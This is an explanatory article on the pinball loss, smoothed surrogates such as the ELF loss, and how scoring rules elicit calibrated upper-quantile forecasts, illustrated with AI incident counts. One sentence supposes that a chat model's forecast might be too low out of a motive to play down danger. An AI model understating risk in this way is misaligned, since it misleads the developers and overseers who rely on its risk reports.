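# Pinball loss, smooth surrogate losses and calibrated upper-quantile forecasts of AI risk

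## What is an upper quantile forecast, and how does the pinball loss score it?

An upper quantile forecast is a number that an uncertain outcome should exceed only with a small probability, chosen by the person asking for the forecast. For example, an AI developer planning for a bad quarter might ask a member of its safety staff, or one of its own models, for a number that next quarter's count of serious incidents has a 1 percent chance of exceeding. An answer of 9 means that the forecaster puts about a 1 percent chance on ten or more incidents. The same forecaster's best guess might be 4. Banks forecast their trading losses this way and call the result value-at-risk.

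The pinball loss is a simple penalty, and it is the usual tool both for judging a quantile forecast afterwards and for giving the forecaster a reason to state what they really believe. Statisticians also use it to compute quantiles from past data, and they have found that a smoothed version computes them more accurately. This might suggest that the pinball loss also misleads forecasters.

### Quantiles, coverage and calibration

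Y is the outcome, and F(x) is the probability that Y is at most x. The quantile at level τ (tau) is the value at which F reaches τ, and an upper quantile is one at a high level such as 0.95 or 0.99. For incident counts, F rises in jumps, so it can jump past τ without equaling it. Steinwart and Christmann (2011), in *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss*, use a definition that also covers this case: t is a τ-quantile if the event Y ≤ t has probability at least τ and the event Y ≥ t has probability at least 1 − τ.

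Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about the number of incidents follow a Poisson distribution with mean 4, the textbook model for counts of independent events. The chance of at most 8 incidents is 97.9 percent, and the chance of at most 9 is 99.2 percent. The 0.99 quantile is therefore 9, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.8 percent rather than exactly 1 percent. If F equaled exactly 0.99 between two counts, every number between them would be a 0.99 quantile. For this reason, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) allows a quantile to be a set of values.

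Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall at or below the stated quantile, and a forecaster is calibrated at level τ if coverage matches τ over many forecasts. Chung, Rumack and Gupta (2023), in *Parity Calibration*, compute coverage by counting at 100 evenly spaced levels, then average the gaps between each level and its coverage. That average suits someone who cares about the whole distribution, but it can hide miscalibration in the tail. A forecaster whose 0.99 quantiles cover only 90 percent of outcomes, and who is perfect at every other level, has an average error of about 0.0009.

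It is also hard to collect enough forecasts to check calibration at the 0.99 level. Quarterly forecasts over five years give only twenty, and a forecaster whose stated 0.99 quantiles are really 0.95 quantiles has a 36 percent chance that none of the twenty outcomes will exceed the bound.

Even with unlimited data, coverage alone would not show that forecasts are useful. A forecaster who answers 1,000 every quarter will cover every outcome and tell the developer nothing. This forecaster is technically miscalibrated, since coverage should be 99 percent and not 100, but someone checking for safety will rarely object that incidents stayed below the bound too often. The forecaster can also bring coverage to almost exactly 99 percent, without making the forecasts any more useful, by answering 0 in one randomly chosen quarter out of every hundred.

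### The pinball loss

The pinball loss charges for distance as well as for being on the wrong side. For a forecast x and an outcome y, the penalty at level τ is

L(x, y) = τ × (y − x) if y ≥ x,

L(x, y) = (1 − τ) × (x − y) if y < x.

Suppose τ is 0.99 and the forecaster reports 9 incidents for a quarter. If 4 happen, the forecast was five too high, at 0.01 each, and the penalty is 0.05. If 9 happen, the penalty is zero. If 15 happen, the forecast was six too low, at 0.99 each, and the penalty is 5.94. Each incident of underestimation is therefore penalized 99 times as heavily as each incident of overestimation. But overestimation is still penalized, so a forecaster who always reports 1,000 scores badly. In the quarter with 4 incidents, that forecast gets a penalty of 9.96, which is more than the forecast of 9 gets in the quarter with 15.

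Why the balance falls exactly at the quantile takes one line of calculus, which *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss* (2021) sets out. Raise the forecast x by a small step. With probability F(x) the outcome lies below, and the penalty grows at rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(x) the outcome lies above, and the penalty shrinks at rate τ. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(1 − τ) × F(x) − τ × (1 − F(x)) = F(x) − τ.

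The slope is negative while F(x) is below τ, so raising the forecast lowers the expected penalty until F(x) exceeds τ, after which it increases the penalty. The minimum is where F(x) = τ, which is by definition the τ-quantile, and there is no other local minimum because F never decreases. For the Poisson forecaster, F jumps past 0.99 at 9, so the slope changes from −0.011 just below 9 to +0.002 just above it. The expected penalties for a range of forecasts are as follows.

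| Report | Chance that the count exceeds it | Expected pinball loss at τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.1% | 0.781 |
| 8 | 2.1% | 0.074 |
| 9 | 0.8% | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.064 |
| 20 | practically none | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | practically none | 9.960 |

Steinwart and Christmann prove in general that the reports that minimise expected pinball loss are exactly the τ-quantiles, as long as the lowest expected loss is finite. That condition could matter for AI harm. If damage in dollars has a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite, every report has an infinite expected penalty and the forecaster has no reason to prefer one to another. Subtracting the penalty for a fixed report, such as zero, from each penalty solves this problem. The subtracted amount depends only on the outcome, so it cannot favour any report, and it keeps the difference bounded. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile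 regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) proves that this modified loss has its minimum at the quantile with no assumption about the mean.

### Consistent scoring functions and proper scoring rules

The property just derived is called consistency. A scoring function is a penalty that depends on a single reported number and the outcome. It is consistent for a quantile if, whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that quantile of those beliefs minimizes the expected penalty. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. The pinball loss is strictly consistent for the τ-quantile whenever the mean is finite, and it is the best known of a family of losses with that property.

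A scoring function that isn't consistent for the quantity being forecast can rank a constant guess above a forecast made with full knowledge of the process. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A statistician knew the process that generated the prices and reported the true mean each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician scored best by a wide margin under squared error, but the pessimist beat her under absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist scored best under relative error. She lost under absolute error because the median minimizes it and she was reporting means. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86.

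A request for a forecast has to be specific. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to do this. The person asking can either state the loss and let the forecaster work out the best answer, or name the quantity, such as the 0.99 quantile, and score it with a loss that is consistent for it. A developer who asks staff how many incidents there could be "at worst" has done neither. One person may answer with a 0.9 quantile and another with a 0.999 quantile, and scoring their answers later can't show whether they disagreed about the risk or interpreted the question differently.

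Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to forecasts of a whole probability distribution or of the probability of one event. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace them to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes an incident has a 30 percent chance minimises their expected score only by reporting 0.3.

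Any consistent scoring function yields a proper scoring rule. For the pinball loss, the rule takes the quantile from the forecaster's full distribution and applies the loss to it. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, because two distributions with the same 0.99 quantile get the same score however much they differ elsewhere. In particular, the score is the same whether the forecaster expects an exceedance of the bound to mean 10 incidents or 10,000.

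A developer who wants to know how bad the tail is should ask for both the quantile and the average outcome within the worst 1 percent of cases, which finance calls expected shortfall or conditional value-at-risk. Gneiting proved that no scoring function is strictly consistent for that average on its own. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) reports that strictly consistent functions do exist for the two numbers together.

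### One loss, different jobs

The same formula can serve largely unrelated purposes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) distinguish two in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. In prediction, a proper score encourages the forecaster to be careful and honest, and in estimation, it provides a loss for fitting a model to data. A third use, grading forecasts after the event, has its own problems.

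Estimation means computing a quantile from outcomes already observed. The developer takes the incident counts for past quarters and finds the number that minimises the average pinball loss over them. The slope calculation still holds, with the observed share of counts at or below x in place of F(x). With fewer than 100 quarters on record, that share reaches 0.99 only at the largest count, so the estimate of the 0.99 quantile is the worst quarter so far. This estimate is legitimate but unstable, and a smoothed loss can do better here. Waghmare and Ziegel note that, in general, scoring rules that agree on the right answer given unlimited data behave differently in finite samples.

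Elicitation means getting a forecaster to report a quantile of what they already believe. The developer announces the loss, waits for the quarter to end, and deducts the penalty from the forecaster's bonus. To choose between reporting 9 and reporting 12, the forecaster compares the expected penalties under their own beliefs. Sampling noise can't affect this comparison because it uses no sample, however much or little data the beliefs are based on. The argument does assume that the forecaster wants to minimise the expected penalty and has no other stake in the answer. Training a model on scored forecasts combines elicitation with estimation. The loss shapes the model's forecasts, as a bonus would shape a person's, but the model is also fitted to a limited number of outcomes.

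Evaluation means grading forecasts once the outcomes are in, usually to choose between forecasters. Fissler and colleagues show what a score adds to a coverage check by simulating a bank whose daily return varies around a mean that changes from day to day. One method sets the one-in-a-hundred bound using the current mean, and a cruder one uses only the long-run spread of returns. Both bounds have correct coverage. They ran 10,000 repetitions of 250 forecasts each. When the bank used the better method, it got a clean pass on a regulator's coverage test in 89 percent of runs, and on a comparison of average pinball losses against the cruder method in 88 percent. When the bank used the cruder method although the better one was available, it still passed the coverage test, but the comparison of losses showed the difference. For normal distributions the lowest expected pinball loss is proportional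 to the standard deviation, so the cruder bound's expected pinball loss is about 41 percent higher.

This is an instance of a general result. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that among forecasters who make ideal use of what they know, the one who knows more gets the lower average score under a strictly consistent scoring function. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, argue that if regulators compared banks this way, banks would have a reason to aim for accuracy. But real forecasters make mistakes, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules, which all reward honesty, can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

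Often, someone asks a chat model for the incident count that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being exceeded, and nobody scores the answer. The answer then depends on the model's earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Telling the model that the pinball loss will score its answer may change the answer, perhaps for the better, because it makes clear which quantity the user wants, but it works only as an instruction. An anonymous staff survey with no payment attached is much the same. If such an answer is far too low, the kink in the pinball loss can't be the cause, because nobody applied the loss. The cause may be ignorance, a misreading of the question, or a motive for playing down the danger.

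A loss can therefore be poor for estimating a quantile from data but right for eliciting one from a forecaster. The pinball loss may waste information when used to estimate a 0.99 quantile from forty quarters of data, and still be exactly the right basis for paying someone to report theirs. Conversely, a loss whose minimum is slightly away from the quantile may give steadier estimates from a small sample but reward a forecaster for reporting a slightly wrong number. Evidence that smoothing improves estimates doesn't show whether it would make forecasters report their upper quantiles more honestly.

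## Why is the pinball loss inefficient for estimating a quantile from data?

The number that minimises the average pinball loss over a sample is the sample quantile, which depends only on how many observations lie on each side of it. With 1,000 observations and τ = 0.99, any value between the tenth and eleventh largest minimises the loss. Doubling the largest observation doesn't change this quantile, and neither does shifting the 989 smallest, as long as none of them crosses it. This protects the estimate from a few extreme values, but it also means the estimate doesn't use how closely the observations cluster on either side of a candidate value, which is evidence about where the true quantile lies.

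### How noisy the sample quantile is

In large samples, the variance of the sample quantile is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where n is the number of independent observations and f is the probability density of the outcome at the true quantile. The formula comes from two steps. Each observation has probability τ of falling at or below the true quantile, so the share of the sample that does so varies around τ with variance τ(1 − τ)/n, like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The sample quantile is the point where the share reaches τ. Near the true quantile, the share rises by about f for each unit of the outcome, so an error of e in the share moves the estimate by e/f. Dividing the variance by f² gives the formula.

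Further into the tail, τ(1 − τ) shrinks, but f² usually shrinks faster, so the standard error grows. For 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard error is 0.040 at the median, 0.067 at the 0.95 quantile and 0.118 at the 0.99 quantile. The density falls from 0.399 at the median to 0.027 at the 0.99 quantile. Luo, Wu and Wu (2026) point out in *ConquerNet* that a low density amplifies the error of any quantile estimator, and that smoothing the loss can't fully correct this.

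Some of the noise is avoidable, though. Someone who knew that the data were normal could estimate the 0.99 quantile as the sample mean plus 2.33 sample standard deviations. The variance of that estimate is about 3.7/n, against 13.9/n for the sample quantile, because every observation contributes to it. But if the real tail is heavier than a normal one, the estimate converges to the wrong number. Smoothing is a compromise that uses nearby observations and assumes only that the density changes gradually near the quantile.

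Statisticians have known for decades that smoothing can improve on the sample quantile. *Smoothing quantile regressions* (Fernandes, Guerre and Horta, 2019) reviews the older results. In 1964 Nadaraya spread each observation over a small interval, which turns the sample's cumulative distribution into a smooth curve, and read the quantile off that curve. In 1979 Parzen smoothed the sample quantiles themselves. Azzalini showed in 1981 that Nadaraya's estimator improves on the sample quantile "at the second order", and Sheather and Marron established a similar result for Parzen's approach in 1990. "Second order" means that the smoothed estimators have the same leading variance as the sample quantile, τ(1 − τ)/(n f²), and that smoothing removes only an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n, so its relative advantage fades as the sample grows.

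### The ELF loss and its optimal bandwidth

Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression*, put the smoothing into the loss itself. They were working on electricity demand forecasts with the French producer EDF, and wanted to model a quantile as a sum of smooth curves, one for each predictor. They call their loss the Extended Log-F, or ELF, loss. If u is the outcome minus the estimate, then up to a constant factor it is

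ELF(u) = (τ − 1) × u + h × log(1 + exp(u/h)).

When u is large and positive, the second term is almost exactly u, so the loss is close to τu. When u is large and negative, the second term is close to zero, so the loss is close to (1 − τ) × |u|. These are the two arms of the pinball loss. Within a few h of zero, the ELF loss curves smoothly from one arm to the other, and as h goes to zero this curve sharpens into the pinball loss's kink.

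The effect on an estimate is easier to see from the slope. Under the pinball loss, the estimate x settles where the share of observations at or below x equals τ, with each observation counting as either one or zero. Under the ELF loss, an observation y counts as

1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y)/h)),

and the estimate settles where the average of these counts equals τ. An observation exactly at x counts as a half. One that lies h below x counts as 0.73, and one that lies 5h below counts as 0.99. Distance now matters, but only for observations close to the estimate.

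Fractional counts are less noisy than ones and zeros. Fasiolo and colleagues show that the variance of a single observation's count falls from τ(1 − τ) to about τ(1 − τ) − hf. The price is a bias. Smoothing replaces the cumulative probability at x with an average over a window around x, and the two differ if the cumulative curve bends there. The difference is about π²h²f′/6, where f′ is the slope of the density. In an upper tail the density is falling, so the bias pushes the estimate slightly too high. For a single quantile with no predictors, the mean squared error is approximately

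[τ(1 − τ) − h f + n h⁴ (π² f′/6)²] / (n f²).

With h = 0, only the first term is left, and this is the variance of the sample quantile. For small h, the saving hf is much larger than the bias term, which depends on h⁴. So some smoothing beats none at any fixed n, at least by this approximation. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best bandwidth:

h* = [9 f / (n π⁴ f′²)]^(1/3).

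The bandwidth h has to shrink as the sample size n grows because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. Smoothing lowers the variance by an amount proportional to h/n and adds a squared bias proportional to h⁴. The mean squared error is smallest when h³ is proportional to 1/n, so with ten times as much data the best bandwidth is about 2.2 times smaller. At that bandwidth, the squared bias offsets a quarter of the reduction in variance.

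In a model with d coefficients, the optimal bandwidth has an extra factor of d inside the brackets, so larger models need more smoothing. This formula assumes the noise has the same distribution for all values of the predictors. Under that assumption, smoothing reduces the variance of every coefficient estimate, while the leading bias affects only the intercept.

### A worked example at the 0.99 quantile

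For a standard normal distribution at τ = 0.99, the density is 0.0267 and its slope is −0.0620. The formulas then give the following results, with percentages relative to the variance of the sample quantile.

| Observations | Expected number above the true quantile | Optimal h | Variance saved | Squared bias added | Net cut in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.19 | 50% | 13% | 37% |
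| 1,000 | 10 | 0.09 | 23% | 6% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 11% | 3% | 8% |

With 100 observations, the root mean squared error falls from 0.37 to 0.30. With 10,000, it falls only from 0.037 to 0.036.

The top row is the least reliable, because these are large-sample formulas and the sample has about one observation in the part of the tail that matters. With exactly 100 observations, any number between the second largest observation and the largest minimises the pinball loss, so the estimate isn't unique. For normal data these two observations average about 2.15 and 2.51, a gap nearly as wide as the standard error. The derivation also treats the slope of the smoothed cumulative curve as known, but the slope varies between samples by roughly half its average value at n = 100 and h = 0.19, and by roughly a quarter at n = 1,000. The 37 percent is therefore only a reason to think that smoothing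 could help a lot in small samples.

Fasiolo and colleagues also need several assumptions:

- The observations are independent draws from the same process.
- The model is able to represent the true quantile, which is unique, and its number of coefficients stays fixed as the data grow.
- The density near the quantile has three continuous, bounded derivatives.
- The penalty that keeps the fitted curves from wiggling becomes negligible next to the loss.
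- The bandwidth shrinks faster than n^(−1/5) but slower than n^(−2/5), which keeps the neglected terms small.

The formula also fails where the density is flat, because it divides by f′. The n^(−1/3) rate requires a tight enough bound on one of the neglected terms. Kaplan and Sun, whose earlier proof Fasiolo and colleagues adapt, seem to have a looser bound, which would rule that rate out.

An AI developer's quarterly incident counts would violate some of these assumptions. Successive quarters share models and safeguards, so the counts aren't independent, and whole-number counts have no density to differentiate. A more basic problem is that even if forty quarters were independent, there would be at least a 67 percent chance that none of them exceeded the true 0.99 quantile. Smoothing makes better use of the observations near the quantile, but it can't make up for missing tail observations.

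Choosing the bandwidth raises a similar difficulty, because the formula needs the density and its slope at the quantile, and in the tail these are harder to estimate than the quantile. Fasiolo and colleagues first model the mean and variance of the outcome, then fit a flexible parametric distribution to the standardised residuals and calculate the density and slope from it. The amount of smoothing therefore depends on a guess about the shape of the tail. A poor guess makes the estimate less efficient, but it still converges to the right quantile as long as the bandwidth keeps shrinking.

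### Convolution smoothing

Fernandes and colleagues derive nearly the same method by smoothing the data instead of the loss. They replace each observation with a narrow distribution of width h, called a kernel, and average the pinball loss over it. This is a convolution of the loss with the kernel. It reproduces Nadaraya's 1964 estimator exactly when there are no predictors. With a logistic kernel, it reproduces the ELF loss, and their formula for the best bandwidth reduces to the one above.

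For example, if the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, smoothing with a small bandwidth h causes no bias because the density is flat. It still reduces the variance from τ(1 − τ)/n to about (τ(1 − τ) − ch)/n, where c is a constant that depends on the kernel.

In 1998 Horowitz smoothed only the jump inside the pinball formula, which leaves an extra term in the slope. Fernandes and colleagues show that this causes larger bias and variance than their own method. Gao, Zheng and Zhu (2025), in *Quantile regression with generalized multiquadric loss function*, replace the kink with a branch of a hyperbola. They too report that variance falls in proportion to the amount of smoothing and that the optimal amount shrinks as n^(−1/3). But they take these theorems from Fernandes and colleagues without a separate proof, and their own bound on the bias includes a logarithmic factor that is missing from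 their formula for the optimum. I would be cautious about the exact constant in that formula.

Simulations by Fernandes and colleagues support the theory at the median. They fitted a straight line to samples of 100 to 1,000 observations with five kinds of noise, repeating each experiment 100,000 times. Smoothing lowered the mean squared error for every kind of noise. With exponential noise, the smoothed estimate of the slope had about 70 percent of the standard estimator's squared error in the smaller samples, and 75 to 80 percent in samples of 500 and 1,000. The confidence intervals were narrower and still had the right coverage. Horowitz's version of smoothing reduced the error less, to 80 percent of the standard estimator's at 100 observations and 90 percent at 250, and did not reduce it in larger samples.

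None of these regressions was for a tail quantile, and the bandwidth rule they used may not carry over to one, because a bandwidth that suits the middle of a distribution can be far too wide for its tail. This standard rule of thumb sets h from the overall spread of the residuals and shrinks it as n^(−1/5), more slowly than is optimal. For the normal example at τ = 0.99, with a Gaussian kernel, their error formula implies that, compared with no smoothing, the rule would cut the squared error by about a third at n = 100, but raise it slightly at n = 1,000 and by more than 40 percent at n = 10,000.

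### Tests on simulated data and electricity demand

Fasiolo and colleagues tested the 0.99 quantile on 100 simulated datasets, in which the outcome depends on three predictors through curved relationships, plus skewed noise from a gamma distribution. They compared their method with gradient boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections and here minimises the pinball loss. They also tested a version of their method that keeps the ELF loss but uses a likelihood to choose how much weight to give the data relative to the penalty on wiggly curves. The table gives the average root mean squared error between the estimated and true quantiles.

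| Method | Median, n = 1,000 | 0.99 quantile, n = 1,000 | Median, n = 10,000 | 0.99 quantile, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF loss, calibrated weighting | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| ELF loss, likelihood weighting | 0.31 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Boosting with pinball loss | 0.32 | 1.67 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

At the 0.99 quantile, the calibrated ELF method's error is a third lower than boosting's when both use 1,000 observations, but only about 5 percent lower when both use 10,000. Fasiolo and colleagues take this as a sign that a smooth loss helps less as data accumulate, which is the direction the theory predicts.

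But the experiment compares whole fitting methods, which differ in much more than the loss. They control the complexity of the curves differently, and boosting used a step size of 0.1 in the smaller samples and 1 in the larger ones. Such choices can matter a lot. The likelihood-weighted version uses the smooth loss, yet its error at n = 10,000 is 60 percent higher than boosting's. The advantage over boosting also fades too quickly for smoothing to be the whole explanation. In squared error, it drops from 57 percent to 9 percent, a factor of about six, whereas the theory predicts a factor of 2.2 for a tenfold increase in data.

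The advantage in computing time is clearer. At the 0.01 quantile with 1,000 observations, calibrating the ELF method took 3.5 seconds, while choosing the number of boosting steps took 0.6 hours. Fast fitting algorithms need a loss with continuous derivatives, so smoothing would be useful even if it didn't improve accuracy.

The electricity test used demand data from a 2014 forecasting competition and from the British and French grids. Fasiolo and colleagues forecast demand in one half-hour of each day, a week ahead, at 20 quantile levels from 0.05 to 0.95. They fitted with the smooth loss but scored the forecasts with the pinball loss. The ELF method was more accurate overall on all three datasets than boosting and than the method that had won the competition, although on the British data every quantile method struggled to beat a simple model with normal errors around the 0.7 level. The test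 provides little evidence about the 0.99 quantile, however. Even at the 0.95 level, five years of daily training data should contain about 90 days above the quantile, far more observations than anyone is likely to have for serious AI incidents.

### Training on every level at once

Besides smoothing, another way to use more of the data is to fit all the quantiles together. In *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), each training step draws a random level τ between 0 and 1, gives it to the model as an input, and applies the pinball loss at that level. The model learns a single function that can return any quantile. The training objective is the expected pinball loss over the random levels.

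Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, found that training one function on every quantile level works well even when only one quantile is needed. Their later paper, *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (2024), shows that this can estimate a single quantile more efficiently than training on that quantile alone. They connect this to the known weakness of the sample quantile. When one function has to fit every level, observations far from the 0.99 quantile help to estimate it.

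The expected pinball loss is an average of ordinary pinball losses and has no bandwidth to choose. The inefficiency therefore comes from estimating one quantile level in isolation, and rounding off the kink is one of several remedies.

The gain depends on how the model assumes the levels are related. Without any constraint, the fitted quantiles can cross, for example with the 0.98 quantile above the 0.99 quantile. Narayan and colleagues prevent this with networks whose output can only rise with τ. They can also restrict the distribution to a fixed shape that the predictors shift and stretch, which carries the same risk as the normal example above. Only 2 percent of random levels lie above 0.98, so the estimate of an extreme quantile depends mostly on the rest of the distribution. This can make the estimate less accurate if the tail doesn't follow the same pattern as the middle.

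### Smoothing in neural networks

Luo and colleagues applied convolution smoothing to neural networks. They trained two network designs on three simulated problems, with and without smoothing, and averaged the squared error over 50 runs. They tried three kernels, which gives 18 comparisons with the unsmoothed network at each sample size and quantile level. At the 0.95 quantile, the highest they tested, smoothing gave a lower average error in only 2 of the 18 comparisons with 1,000 observations, but in 13 with 5,000 and 17 with 10,000.

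The paper describes the improvement as holding "across the board", but it does not hold in the smallest samples. This is also the reverse of the pattern expected from the variance theory, in which smoothing helps most when data are scarce. Smoothing probably helps here by making the networks easier to train. In one of the settings, the bandwidth at n = 10,000 was 0.001. If the variance formula for simpler models is a rough guide, so little smoothing should reduce the error by less than a tenth of a percent, but the error fell by 8 to 17 percent. On one problem, the deeper unsmoothed network had three times as much error with 10,000 observations as with 5,000, which looks like a training failure rather than sampling noise.

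When the bandwidth was chosen by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data, the result was less one-sided in the one small-sample setting that is easy to compare. With 1,000 observations, two of the three kernels beat the unsmoothed network at the 0.95 quantile. In predicting body mass index from real data on about 70,000 people, the differences in pinball loss were under 1 percent. Training with smoothing generally took about 80 percent as long as training without it.

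Luo and colleagues also prove that their smoothed networks learn at close to the best possible rate. This shows that a small enough bandwidth does no harm, but it doesn't show that smoothing is better, because Padilla and colleagues had already shown that networks trained on the plain pinball loss learn at a near-optimal rate.

### What "suboptimal" means here

When Fasiolo and colleagues call the pinball loss statistically suboptimal, they mean that its estimates are noisier than necessary in a finite sample. The estimates still converge to the right quantile as data accumulate, and the relative improvement from optimal smoothing shrinks towards zero. A smooth loss converges to the same quantile only if its bandwidth keeps shrinking as the data grow. In the normal example, the best bandwidth for 100 observations is 0.19. If a developer kept using that bandwidth with more data, the approximation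 implies that the plain pinball loss would give the more accurate estimate beyond about 400 observations.

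## What does a smooth loss reward a forecaster for reporting?

Suppose the developer scores a forecaster with the ELF loss instead of the pinball loss, and the forecaster is certain that there will be exactly 4 incidents next quarter. Every quantile of that belief is 4, but with τ = 0.99 and h = 0.2, the forecaster minimises the penalty by reporting 4.92. The slope of the ELF loss at a report x is 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 4)/h)) − 0.99, which is zero only at x = 4 + h × log(99), or about 4 + 4.6h.

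Smoothing the pinball loss has the same effect on the expected penalty as adding random noise to the outcome. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the target quantile of the noisy outcome, which in most upper tails is higher than the same quantile of the outcome itself.

### Smoothing as noise

The standard logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with variance π²/3 and slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. If Z is drawn from it, the ELF loss is exactly the average pinball loss from comparing the report x with y + hZ instead of y. Tan, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *High-Dimensional Quantile Regression*, describe convolution smoothing as "random smoothing" in this sense.

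The slope of the expected penalty, which is F(x) − τ without noise, becomes

P(Y + hZ ≤ x) − τ,

which is zero at the τ-quantile of Y + hZ.

The pinball loss would have the same problem if the developer recorded the outcome with error. If some incidents go unreported and others get counted twice, a forecaster does best by reporting the 0.99 quantile of the recorded count rather than of the true count.

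### How far the best report moves

For small h, the size of the shift comes from a short expansion. The probability P(Y + hZ ≤ x) is the average of F(x − hZ) over the noise. To second order, F(x − hZ) is F(x) − hZ f(x) + ½h²Z² f′(x), where f is the density and f′ its slope. Z averages zero and Z² averages π²/3, so the probability is about F(x) + (π²/6) h² f′(x). Setting this equal to τ near the true quantile q gives

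shift ≈ −(π²/6) h² f′(q) / f(q).

The noise pushes some outcomes from below q to above it, and others from above to below. If the density is falling at q, more outcomes lie just below q than just above it, so more cross upwards than downwards. The report therefore has to be higher than q for only 1 percent of the noisy outcomes to exceed it.

If the density is rising at q, smoothing lowers the best report, and this can happen even at a high quantile. Suppose a forecaster puts 98.5 percent probability on an ordinary outcome, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and 1.5 percent on a major accident, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The 0.99 quantile is then about 9.57, where the density is still rising, and smoothing with h = 0.2 lowers the best report by about 0.03.

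For a standard normal distribution, f′(q)/f(q) is −q. At τ = 0.99 and h = 0.2, the shift is 1.645 × 0.04 × 2.33, or 0.15. The best report moves from 2.33 to about 2.48, the 99.3 percent level, which the outcome exceeds about once in 150 times rather than once in 100. The table gives best reports for other bandwidths, computed from the exact distribution of the outcome plus noise.

| h | Best report at τ = 0.99 | Chance that the outcome exceeds it |
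|---|---|---|
| 0 (pinball loss) | 2.33 | 1.00% |
| 0.05 | 2.34 | 0.97% |
| 0.1 | 2.36 | 0.90% |
| 0.2 | 2.48 | 0.66% |
| 0.5 | 3.20 | 0.07% |

The approximation is good up to h = 0.2, but at h = 0.5 it gives 3.28 instead of 3.20. The noise argument also applies to whole-number counts, but the approximation doesn't, because they have no density. The forecaster with Poisson beliefs, whose 0.99 quantile is 9 incidents, would do best under the ELF loss with h = 1 by reporting about 10.8. Under those beliefs, the chance of exceeding 10.8 is 0.3 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for 9.

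The shift also depends on how steeply the tail falls. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, smoothing with h = 0.2 adds about 0.07 to a 0.99 quantile of 4.61. For a power law in which the chance of exceeding y is 1/y², it adds only 0.02 to a 0.99 quantile of 10. For other kinds of noise, half the noise's variance replaces π²/6 in the formula. Tan and colleagues prove that the remaining error is at most of order h³ if the slope of the density doesn't change too abruptly.

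### Why the shift can pay in estimation but not in elicitation

In estimation, the shift can be worth accepting because smoothing also makes the estimate less noisy. A forecaster who already knows their own distribution has no noise to reduce. They know their 0.99 quantile is 2.33, but the smooth loss rewards them for reporting 2.48. The shift doesn't average out over many quarters, because it is in the same direction each time the forecaster's beliefs have the same shape. A forecaster who does need to estimate the quantile from data can smooth in their own calculations and still be scored with the pinball loss.

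The size of the upward shift depends on the forecaster's beliefs, which the developer can't see. Under the same loss, one person's answer may be a 99.1 percent bound and another's a 99.9 percent bound, so the developer can't compare them. A bound that is too high errs on the side of caution, but a developer who wants more caution can ask for the 0.995 quantile instead.

### Why a consistent score needs a kink

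No smooth loss can avoid this shift for quantiles in general. If q is the forecaster's τ-quantile, it can be the best report only if the expected slope of the loss at q is zero. If the forecaster's beliefs change so that some of the outcomes above q move further up, the quantile stays the same, so the expected slope must still be zero. This can hold for every such change only if all outcomes above q contribute the same slope, however far away they are. Likewise, all outcomes below q must contribute the same slope as each other. With probability τ below q and 1 − τ above, the slopes below and above balance only if they are in the ratio 1 − τ to −τ. The slope must therefore jump as the outcome crosses q, but in a smooth loss like ELF it changes gradually.

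Thomson in 1979 and Saerens in 2000 proved the full result, which Gneiting states with three conditions on the score S(x, y):

- It is never negative, and it is zero when x = y.
- It is continuous in the report x.
- Its slope in x exists and is continuous wherever x differs from y.

Such a score is consistent for the τ-quantile, for every distribution confined to a bounded range, if and only if it has the form

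S(x, y) = (1 − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)) if x ≥ y,

S(x, y) = τ × (g(y) − g(x)) if x < y,

where g never decreases. Gneiting calls these scores generalised piecewise linear, because each is the pinball loss applied after transforming both numbers by g. If g is strictly increasing, the score is strictly consistent for every distribution under which g(Y) has a finite mean.

As the report x rises past the outcome y, the slope of the score jumps by g′(y), from −τ g′(y) to (1 − τ) g′(y), so the score has a kink at y unless g′(y) is zero. A score with no kink at any outcome would need g′ to be zero everywhere, and then every report would get a penalty of zero. A strictly increasing g can be flat at a single point, as x³ is at zero, but not over an interval. A strictly consistent score therefore has kinks at some outcomes in every interval.

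The ELF loss breaks the first condition because it isn't zero when x = y, but this doesn't exempt it from the result. If a forecaster is certain of y, every quantile is y, so any consistent score must be lowest at x = y. Subtracting the score's value at x = y then satisfies the first condition without changing which report is best. The ELF loss isn't lowest at x = y, as the report of 4.92 showed.

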